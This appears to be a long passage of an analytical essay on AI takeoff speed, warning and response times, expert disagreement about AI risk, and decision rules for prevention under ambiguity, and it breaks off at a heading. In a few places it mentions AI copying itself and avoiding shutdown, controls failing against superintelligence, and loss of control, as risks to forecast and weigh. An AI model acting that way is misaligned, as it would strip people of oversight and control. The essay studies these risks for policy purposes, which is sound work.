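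Sceptics such as Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, question whether the feedback is strong enough to produce a takeoff at all. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, but that the change seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. A new training method can produce this pattern without AI doing any of the research, and the effect may fade once companies have fully exploited the method.

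### How much AI research AI now does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, the AI company Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic also proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents.

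A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated each type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

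Claude may overrate its own contribution, though a constant bias would not explain the rise since February. More importantly, the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. By Amdahl's law, speeding up the 26 per cent alone could not have made research more than 1.35 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment that AI was multiplying overall progress by 1.7. The two figures are compatible because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

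Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the speed-up in researchers' work from METR's central estimate that AI progress has doubled in speed. AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of progress, it must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3. Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra guessed that the current figure is about 10, because months of faster progress have also used up easy discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

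The two figures agree, but both are uncertain. Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power limits progress fairly weakly. If labour were a poor substitute for computing power, a company could not double its progress this way at all. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely for Claude Mythos. Kwa (2026) calculated that the eightfold rise in Anthropic's daily code output by the second quarter of 2026 implied a more than twofold speed-up, if the quality of the code had not changed.

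The doubling is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the strictest versions of the computing limit, under which the gains should already be levelling off.

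### Warning time and response time

Suppose a warning comes s months before the last moment when action could still prevent the harm, and a response takes r months. The warning is usable only if s is greater than r.

Suppose the warning sign is how much AI speeds up research, and the point of no return comes when research is 64 times as fast as it would be without AI. The speedup starts at 2 times, and the next doubling takes six months. The table shows how much time is left if a government acts on the first sign, and if it waits for the speedup to reach 8 times.

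| Months left (s) | Fast: each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last | Steady: each takes equally long | Slow: each takes 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning at a boost of 2 | 17 | 30 | 45 |
| Warning at a boost of 8 | 6 | 18 | 31 |

If a response takes 12 months, a warning at 2 months comes in time in all three cases. A warning at 8 months comes in time in the slow and the steady cases but too late in the fast one. If a response takes 24 months, even the warning at 2 months comes too late in the fast case. These response times are assumptions, since no government has yet had to stop a takeoff.

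The warning also has to reach the people who must act on it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so this delay probably did little harm. In the fast case, however, a delay of nearly four months would cut the 17 months to 13, leaving about one month to decide on a response that takes 12 months.

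A government that does not know the takeoff speed has to consider the chance, q, that the warning will be usable. In the earlier example of an irreversible project, going ahead was worth 0.5, while waiting was worth 1.5 with news and nothing without it. Waiting is now worth 1.5q, so it is better only if q is above one third.

We can roughly estimate q from Lifland's forecast. Suppose the warning comes when the Automated Coder arrives, and the point of no return is superintelligence. A response that takes one year then has a 70 per cent chance of being in time, so waiting is worth 1.05. A response that takes three years has a 40 per cent chance, so waiting is worth 0.6, only slightly more than going ahead. Both chances are lower if people lose control before superintelligence arrives.

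### What a fast takeoff does to the case for prevention

If AI takes off faster than anyone can respond, the effect in the theorem is the same as if nothing were learned between the two periods. Researchers may still discover the danger, but nobody can act on the discovery in time. Holding back then has no option value, so it can be justified only by present beliefs.

In the project example, the planner earns 1 by starting early and then either gains 3 or loses 4. With usable news, the planner should hold back if the chance of the loss is above 25 per cent, because the expected loss then exceeds the early gain. Without usable news, holding back means giving up the project, so the chance must be above 57 per cent. If the possible loss is 100 instead of 4, the thresholds fall to 1 per cent and about 4 per cent. A fast takeoff therefore weakens this argument for restraint, but a large enough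 catastrophe can justify restraint even without any prospect of learning.

This planner is risk-neutral, whereas in the toxic-product model the effect also depends on relative risk aversion, γ. If early consumption represents early use of a risky AI system, a slow takeoff corresponds to the cases with news in the earlier numerical example, and a fast takeoff corresponds to the case without news.

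If people can reverse early use, moving from a slow to a fast takeoff raises prevention when γ is above 1 and lowers it when γ is below 1. In the example, early use falls from 4.0 to 2.9 when γ = 2 and rises from 2.3 to 10.0 when γ = 0.5.

If early use is permanent, a fast takeoff also removes the option value of restraint. With γ = 1, early use rises from 4.3 to 5.6. With γ = 2, it falls only from 3.1 to 2.9, because the two changes nearly cancel. Evidence on how people trade consumption between periods favours cases that behave like γ above 1, so in this model a fast takeoff probably justifies somewhat more prevention, though the difference may be small.

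All these comparisons unrealistically hold the danger constant. A fast takeoff would leave less time to correct a system's faults, so it should make serious harm more likely. The model also assumes that people control their later use of the technology, even if they must choose it without news. In a takeoff, early use might determine how much AI the world ends up with, in which case the first decision would affect the risk in both periods. Both considerations favour prevention whatever γ is, and they could easily outweigh the effect of losing the news.

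### Preparing a response in advance

Governments can also shorten r before any warning comes by passing the necessary laws, training inspectors and agreeing with other states on what would trigger a slowdown. The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work.

Suppose preparation shortens the time a government needs to respond from three years to one. Preparation then makes a difference only if takeoff lasts between one and three years, which has a 30 per cent chance on Lifland's forecast. The government could respond in time to a slower takeoff without preparing, and would be too late for a faster one even if it had prepared. In the project example, preparation raises the value of waiting from 0.6 to 1.05, so it is worth up to 0.45. The calculation doesn't involve prudence or risk aversion, so this reason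 to act early holds for any γ.

Advanced AI might help governments respond faster, which would weaken the case for preparing now. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider which problems can wait for superintelligent help and argue that some opportunities to act will close before it arrives. Amdahl's law also limits how much AI can speed up governments. If half of a 12-month response is negotiation and voting that AI cannot hurry, the response will take at least six months however good the AI is. Early preparation is therefore most valuable for steps that depend on human agreement.

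### Early signs of takeoff speed

Present uncertainty about takeoff speed can shrink or shift quickly. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed to emerge within a year, and thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more. METR's assessment came 11 months later and changed several observers' minds. Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but within three months came to expect it by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

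But the assessment measured how fast AI was progressing, while forecasting takeoff requires knowing whether each doubling will take more or less time than the last. In the example above, an observer must watch at least two doublings to tell. In the fast case these take ten months, leaving only six months before the point of no return. A government that needs longer than that to respond would have to start before it knew which kind of takeoff it faced. Real measurements are also much less precise than those in the example.

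The arrival date of advanced AI may give an earlier clue to the speed of takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the conditions that bring advanced AI early also tend to make takeoff fast. Among runs in which AI automates coding in 2027, 35 per cent have doublings that speed up more than in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 17 per cent of all runs. By this reasoning, the group's November shift to earlier dates should also have raised its probability of a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo was unsure about the connection, because a late takeoff could draw on far more computing power and so be very fast too.

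Anthropic's warning sign is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thought the company had already crossed this threshold by November. The sign appears early enough to be useful, but it does not distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one, and METR has asked for more measures that change before progress does.

One thing to measure is AI's research judgement, which matters most once AI has automated coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude and human researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice matched or beat the human one 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Kokotajlo wanted a careful study every six months of how much AI speeds up programmers, so that forecasters could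 extrapolate from the results. Fixed tests stay useful for less time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the published results in one benchmark to reaching its ceiling within 15 months, after which it could no longer measure improvement.

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems and data. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, so ongoing access could shorten the delay before outsiders see a warning. If the delay in the fast example fell from nearly four months to one month, a government would have about 16 months to respond instead of 13.

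## Experts who disagree about AI

Gollier and colleagues' theorem assumes that society starts with one probability distribution and revises it by Bayes' rule. A government that asks experts about advanced AI gets several distributions, and the experts may still disagree after seeing the same evidence for years. The government then has to decide how much prevention to undertake without knowing whose probabilities to use.

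### Two accounts of AI's future

The best-known dispute began in April 2025, when two groups published opposing accounts of AI's future. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others wrote *AI 2027*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published.

The AI 2027 group expects AI companies to automate their own research, with AI then building ever better AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group expected this loop to begin within two to ten years. It saw little to slow the companies down, because they face few regulations and already use their own newest models.

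Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that organisations take a long time to build reliable products, retrain staff and change their rules. Even very fast progress in the laboratory would therefore have gradual effects. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The two groups also disagree about what divides them. The AI 2027 group thinks the key disagreement is over self-improvement, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their essay. They explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

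They have since given self-improvement more attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that their framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) plan to measure progress towards self-improvement. They see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended research. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

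### Why shared evidence has not settled the dispute

Evidence can favour one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under one than the other. In July 2025 members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few years at a two-day workshop and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out what they agreed on. AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. AI that could do virtually everything as well as the best humans would probably not arrive before 2029. If it did arrive within a decade, even Narayanan and Kapoor would not call it normal.

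Suppose a government thinks two groups of experts are equally likely to be right. One group gives some event in the next two years a 60 per cent chance and the other 50 per cent. If the event happens, the government's belief in the first group rises from 50 to about 55 per cent, and if it doesn't, that belief falls to about 44 per cent. On average, this removes only 1 per cent of the variance in the government's belief about which group is right. The government is very uncertain now and can expect to learn almost nothing over the two years, however far apart the groups' forecasts for 2040 are.

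Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will come slowly whether or not its capabilities advance quickly, so evidence about capabilities does little to change their views. They wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. They also think benchmarks are a poor measure of the skills that real jobs require. The AI 2027 group accepts that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but thinks it is smaller and treats some benchmarks as important evidence about the automation of research.

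Experts also disagree about what current AI use shows. One study found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor took the low share of hours as a sign that adoption was still shallow. The AI 2027 group replied that hours are a poor measure of influence, since an official could take a country's tariff rate from a chatbot in a single session.

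The groups' short-term forecasts have diverged since the workshop. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, while Kapoor and his co-authors thought that AI could not yet do open-ended research. A government should therefore learn more in the next year or two than the workshop suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted that self-improving AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. But if AI automates research and the wider economy still changes slowly, each group will be able to claim that the evidence supports its view.

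### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion reduces disagreement among forecasters. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity, who made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams over several months. The debate did little to close the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent.

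The institute then chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find the sources of their disagreement. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5 per cent, or one percentage point.

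The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed, as is the disagreement between the AI 2027 group and Narayanan and Kapoor.

When the institute scored the forecasts on all the questions with known answers, it found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The experts were better than the superforecasters at predicting AI progress. In 2022, for example, they gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' better forecasts are a reason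 to trust them about AI progress, but only a weak reason to trust them about extinction.

### What each group recommends

The AI 2027 group wants governments to slow AI down. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders (AI Futures Project, summary on the *AI 2040* website). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead.

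Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They would fund better defences for hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because everyone would then depend on the same few systems and a single leak could defeat the policy. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on harm that has already occurred. They estimate that limiting access to the best models gains at most a few months.

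Both groups support outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and rules that make companies disclose their safety measures. A government can adopt these without deciding who is right. The choice is harder for measures that would help if one group is right and do harm if the other is. For example, releasing powerful models openly gives more people the means to defend themselves if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence impossible to control.

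Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual way of making such a choice, which is to weight each outcome by its probability. They argue that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model. The AI 2027 group replies that the same is true of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a more solid risk. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 between 16 and 40 per cent.

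Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI does disastrous harm by pursuing goals nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The AI 2027 group objects that this category encourages governments to treat a very uncertain danger as if it did not exist.

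A speculative risk in this sense is one that researchers expect to learn a lot more about, which is no reason to give it less weight. If research will settle the question in time, option value favours postponing any irreversible step, whether that is building an expensive defence or releasing a dangerous system. Astronomers could measure the asteroid again before anyone paid for a mission to deflect it, because 2032 was years away. The AI 2027 group doubts that governments have that much time with AI.

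### Ways to decide without agreed probabilities

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a loss of 100 at 4 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent. A measure that costs 5.5 would halve the chance, whoever is right. Including its cost, the measure would raise the expected loss from 4 to 7.5 if the first expert is right, and lower it from 20 to 15.5 if the second is right.

The simplest approach is to average the experts' probabilities. The average probability of a loss is 12 per cent without the measure and 11.5 per cent with it, so the planner adopts the measure. Averaging restores the single distribution that the theorem assumes, because the planner can treat which expert is right as one more unknown and apply Bayes' rule to it. If each probability covers one year, a year without a loss lowers the planner's estimate from 12 to 11.3 per cent, and a loss raises it to 17.3 per cent.

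But some forecasters average by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme opinions on either side similar influence. For 4 and 20 per cent, this method gives 9.3 per cent. Halving that risk saves only 4.6, so the planner should reject the measure. For the institute's two groups, whose estimates were 0.12 and 20 per cent, the ordinary average is 10 per cent and the geometric one is 1.7 per cent.

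In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who cannot settle on one distribution. The planner keeps a set of distributions and judges each option by its expected result under whichever distribution is worst for that option. Under this rule, the measure scores 15.5 against 20, and the planner would pay up to 10 for it. A planner who averages the distributions would pay up to 6.

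Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced a less extreme rule, smooth ambiguity aversion, in 2005. The planner works out the expected result under each expert's distribution, gives extra weight to the bad ones, and then averages. One version squares each expected loss, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result is 12.2 with the measure and 14.4 without it. Higher powers represent stronger aversion to ambiguity, and very high ones give almost the same answers as the worst-case rule.

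Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, measures how much worse each option is than the best one available in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If the low-risk expert is right, the measure costs 3.5 more than doing nothing. If the high-risk expert is right, doing nothing costs 4.5 more than the measure. The planner therefore adopts the measure, because its largest regret is smaller. If the planner can apply the measure to part of the danger at a proportionate cost, covering 56 per cent of it lowers the largest regret to about 2. Minimax regret therefore often favours dividing resources between policies that suit different experts.

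All these rules except the geometric average favour the measure when its cost is known. Suppose instead that experts put the cost at 0 or 11, and that either cost could be paired with either risk. Each cell below gives the score with the measure, then the score without it. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Cost is 5.5 | Cost is 0 or 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 11.5, 12 | 11.5, 12 |
| Worst case | 15.5, 20 | 21, 20 |
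| Smooth aversion, using squares | 12.2, 14.4 | 13.4, 14.4 |
| Minimax regret | 3.5, 4.5 | 9, 10 |

The measure now fails the worst-case rule, because the worst case combines the higher risk with the higher cost. Caution about the remedy therefore works against caution about the danger. The measure fails the smooth rule only when aversion to ambiguity is very strong, which in this version means using the fifteenth power or higher.

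The result also depends on which combinations of opinions the planner considers. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment is low and the cost of restrictions is high, while the AI 2027 group thinks roughly the reverse. If the planner considers only these two views, the measure leads to a total of 13 on the first and 10 on the second. Its worst case is then 13, and the worst-case rule favours it again. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mixing parts of the two worldviews, which they think produces an inconsistent position. If they are right, the planner should exclude the combination of high risk and high cost that led the rule to reject the measure.

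### Ambiguity aversion and the amount of prevention

Aversion to ambiguity does not always increase prevention. Gollier showed in 2011 that investors who are unsure of the distribution of an asset's returns may hold more of the asset if they are more averse to ambiguity, unless further conditions apply. More averse investors give more weight to the distributions under which their whole portfolio does badly, but another unit of the asset may still be worth buying under some of those distributions. People who use the toxic product in the original model face the same kind of choice, so ambiguity about the harm need not make them use less of it.

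David Alary, Gollier and Treich applied the smooth rule to insurance and prevention in 2013. They found conditions under which ambiguity aversion increases self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, but reduces self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a loss by the same number of percentage points whichever expert is right, so its benefit is the same in both cases. Paying for it still hurts more if the high-risk expert is right, because people are then more likely to suffer the loss and need the money. Ambiguity aversion gives the high-risk expert more weight, which makes the precaution less attractive.

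A precaution may also work only against the milder danger. Suppose a measure that costs 1 removes the whole risk if the low-risk expert is right and does nothing otherwise. Averaging favours the measure because it lowers the total cost from 12 to 11, but the worst-case rule rejects it because it raises the total cost from 20 to 21. The AI 2027 group thinks that monitoring and other controls will help with weaker AI and fail against superintelligence. A planner who considers only superintelligence would refuse to pay for such controls, even cheap ones that would help if AI turned out to be normal technology.

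Estimates of how much ambiguity aversion affects climate policy also vary. In 2013, Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal applied the smooth rule to some twenty published distributions for climate sensitivity. They found that ambiguity aversion raised the value of cutting emissions, by a little when economic damage rose gently with temperature and potentially by a lot when it rose steeply. In Jensen and Traeger's model, by contrast, ambiguity aversion hardly changed the best carbon tax. The severity of the worst outcomes seems to matter more than ambiguity aversion itself.

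### Plans that people abandon when news arrives

A planner who follows the worst-case rule may later have reason to break their own plan. Suppose an AI system has one fault, in its data, software or hardware. Experts agree that the chance of a data fault is one third, but they disagree completely about how to divide the other two thirds between software and hardware. A test will show whether the fault is in the hardware. If it is, engineers will repair it. If not, they will have time to repair either the data or the software, but not both.

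Before the test, the better plan is to repair the software if the hardware turns out to be sound. This plan has exactly a two-thirds chance of success, because it works whenever the fault is in the software or the hardware. Planning to repair the data instead could have only a one-third chance of success, if hardware faults are impossible.

Suppose the test rules out a hardware fault. Every expert now puts the chance of a data fault at one third or more, but the chance of a software fault could be zero. Under the worst-case rule, the planner should therefore repair the data, contrary to the plan. How the two thirds was divided between hardware and software faults matters now, but it didn't before the test because the plan covered both.

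A planner who foresees this change of mind gets no value from the test. The best guaranteed chance of success is one third without the test and still one third with it, because the planner will end up repairing the data. The theorem relies on the idea that information never hurts, and almost always helps, someone who is free to ignore it. That reasoning fails here, so the theorem's results do not apply to planners who use the worst-case rule.

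Epstein, whose lemma underlies the theorem, showed with Martin Schneider in 2003 how to avoid such reversals. The planner must enlarge the set of distributions until it combines every possible probability of a test result with every possible belief after that result. In the example, every expert puts the chance that the fault is in the data at one third, but the planner can keep the plan only by giving up that agreed figure and allowing for the possibility that the fault is certainly in the data.

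Another solution is to choose a complete rule in advance and follow it whatever the evidence turns out to be. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider this appropriate when the decision-maker has to commit, as when designing an algorithm. They note that it is controversial otherwise, because evidence that might have appeared but did not can then influence the decision.

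### Outcomes nobody has listed

All these methods start from a list of possible outcomes, and the list may be incomplete. Dominitz and Manski mention a model of American monetary policy from 1960 onwards in which the central bank weighs three theories of the economy. The economists who built it gave two of the theories a starting probability of 1 per cent each, although nobody had developed either one by 1959.

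Dominitz and Manski suggest giving each outcome a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how fully it belongs on the list of possible outcomes. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so the planner can raise one number without lowering the others. They also assign a degree of membership to an unlisted outcome. The planner cannot describe this outcome but may be able to put bounds on how much better one policy would be than another if it occurred.

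In the earlier example, suppose that the measure costs 7 and that both experts' views have full membership. The total loss is 9 or 17 with the measure, depending on which expert is right, and 4 or 20 without it. Adding the losses under the two views gives 26 with the measure and 24 without it, which favours doing nothing. Minimax regret also favours doing nothing, because the largest regret is 3 for doing nothing and 5 for the measure.

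We can now add an unlisted outcome with a membership of 0.1. If the measure would do between 30 and 80 units of good in that case, it gains at least 3 in the weighted sum, which outweighs its deficit of 2. If it would do between 0 and 80, the gain could be anything from 0 to 8, so the weighted sum doesn't settle whether to adopt the measure. Minimax regret still gives an answer, in favor of the measure, because the largest regret from doing nothing is now 8 and the largest from adopting the measure is 5.

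Dominitz and Manski interpret the precautionary principle as an assumption that surprises will mostly be bad for the risky option and not for the safe one. They suggest that rapid cuts in emissions may be a safe option in this sense. With AI, it is harder to say which option is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting access to AI could itself cause a disaster nobody expects. If the measure might do 80 units of harm in the unlisted case as easily as 80 units of good, the largest regret is 8 either way, and minimax regret no longer favours either choice.

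Weighting by membership does not work well with the worst-case rule. If every outcome has a positive value, multiplying an impossible outcome's value by its membership of 0 gives it the lowest score. The planner would then base the decision on an outcome that cannot happen.

### Stopping, permitting or waiting

Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from noisy evidence, to work out when a regulator should stop waiting. A regulator can mistakenly stop a safe technology, which deprives society of its benefits, or permit a harmful one, which causes damage. R is the expected loss from the first mistake divided by the expected loss from the second, accounting for how likely the technology is to be safe or harmful. If R is low enough, the regulator should stop the technology at once (a red light), and if it is high enough, the regulator should permit it (a green light).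 In between, the regulator should wait and monitor (an amber light).

The limits of the amber range depend on how well the evidence separates harmful technologies from safe ones. Suppose safe technologies give an average reading of 0 on some test and harmful ones an average of d′, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. In the standard model, the regulator should stop any technology with a reading above

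d′/2 + ln(R)/d′.

Suppose mistakenly permitting the technology has 20 times the expected loss of mistakenly stopping it, so R is 0.05. With a weak test (d′ = 1), the cutoff is −2.5. Fewer than 1 per cent of safe technologies would score below that and pass, so the regulator has little reason to wait for the result and should stop the technology now. With a strong test (d′ = 3), the cutoff is 0.5, and 69 per cent of safe technologies would pass, so waiting for the result is worthwhile, provided little harm can occur in the meantime.

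This approach requires the regulator to compare the two costs. Kaivanto argues that the milder forms of the precautionary principle allow this comparison, and so does the mild form of the "innovation principle". European industrial firms have promoted the innovation principle since 2013, and it asks regulators to assess effects on innovation. The strictest form of the precautionary principle does not allow the comparison, because it forbids an activity until scientists have shown that no damage will occur. Narayanan and Kapoor see a limit to such comparisons. They believe that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they do not know how to measure the harm of breaking that principle.

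If the evidence cannot separate harmful technologies from safe ones at all, d′ is 0 and the amber range disappears. The regulator should then stop the technology if R is below one and permit it if R is above one. Kaivanto points out that people who do not trust scientists are in this position however good the research is. Each group then acts on its own estimate of the costs, so society divides into those who want an immediate ban and those who want immediate approval.

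The two AI groups have not reached that point, because they accept some of the same evidence. In 2025 they were working together on measurements that would show early which of their two futures was approaching. If both groups trusted a test, both would have a reason to wait for its result, even if they still disagreed about the costs.

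## Adopting a technology that may prove disastrous

Nobody can test an AI system until someone has built it. In the model of the toxic product, by contrast, researchers report their evidence no matter how much of the product people consume. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls this learning by waiting, because the evidence comes with time. It distinguishes this from learning by doing, where the evidence comes from developing the technology further or using it more widely. Economic models of AI adoption give conflicting advice largely because they assume different kinds of learning.

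### Learning from years without a disaster

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will strike at a random date, and every sector that keeps using the technology after that will suffer damage in proportion to the technology's quality. Some sectors will be unable to switch back. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to remove language models even after discovering that the models harm learning.

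Let p be the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ the yearly rate at which a disaster then arrives, and η the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The new technology produces N in a sector and the old one O. Damage is D times N, the discount rate is r, and the two technologies grow at rates g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub>. When D is at least 1, a risk-neutral planner switches a sector to the new technology if

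N − O > pλη · [O/(r − g<sub>O</sub>) + (D − 1)N/(r − g<sub>N</sub>)].

The left side is the extra output now. On the right, pλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss from getting stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

Each year without a disaster lowers p. If λ is 5 per cent, the odds that the technology is dangerous halve about every 14 years. Once the new technology is well ahead of the old one and p is small, halving p roughly doubles the excess damage that the planner is willing to risk. The planner therefore adopts the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, then in the others at an increasing pace.

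In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set p, the probability of disaster, at 20 per cent. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, that half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and that damage ranges from one to five times output. The two technologies start equally good, the old one grows by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. They report that full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

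| Years until the planner switches | New technology grows 2.6 per cent | New technology grows 3.8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The first sectors | 18 | 9 |
| Half the sectors | 35 | 48 |
| All sectors | 43 | 59 |

Some of the early delay has little to do with danger, because adopting a technology that starts no better than the old one brings no gain at first. If the slower-growing technology started 20 per cent better, the first sectors would switch after 3 years instead of 18. The last would still switch only after 35 years, because the planner will not risk damage of five times output until p has fallen a long way.

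### Why faster progress can slow adoption

In the example, the planner starts using the faster-growing technology earlier because it soon outperforms the old one. After about 22 years, though, the planner uses it in fewer sectors than the slower-growing one. Damage grows with the technology's quality, so it rises every year in a sector that is stuck with a fast-improving technology. The present value of the excess damage is about 71 times its first-year level at 2.6 per cent growth and 500 times at 3.8 per cent. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

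This result depends on the growth rate being very close to the discount rate. If the discount rate is 5 per cent instead of 4, the faster technology reaches every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after 36, so the paradox disappears from the example. It also disappears in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, because faster growth always speeds up adoption there. The result therefore matters for AI mainly if the harm could be very large and people value the distant future almost as much as the present.

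Firms adopt sooner than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm counts damage of 4 as 2 and damage of 5 as about 2.2, the last sectors switch after about 31 years in the slow case and 40 in the fast one. A separate tax for each sector could fully correct this early adoption. If such a tax is not feasible, regulators generally cannot reach the best outcome, but temporarily banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors can still be better than no regulation.

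In the slow case, nobody uses the new technology for 18 years, yet p falls from 20 to about 9 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. If that is false, the planner would be as unsure after 18 years of waiting as at the start.

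### Evidence that comes only from use

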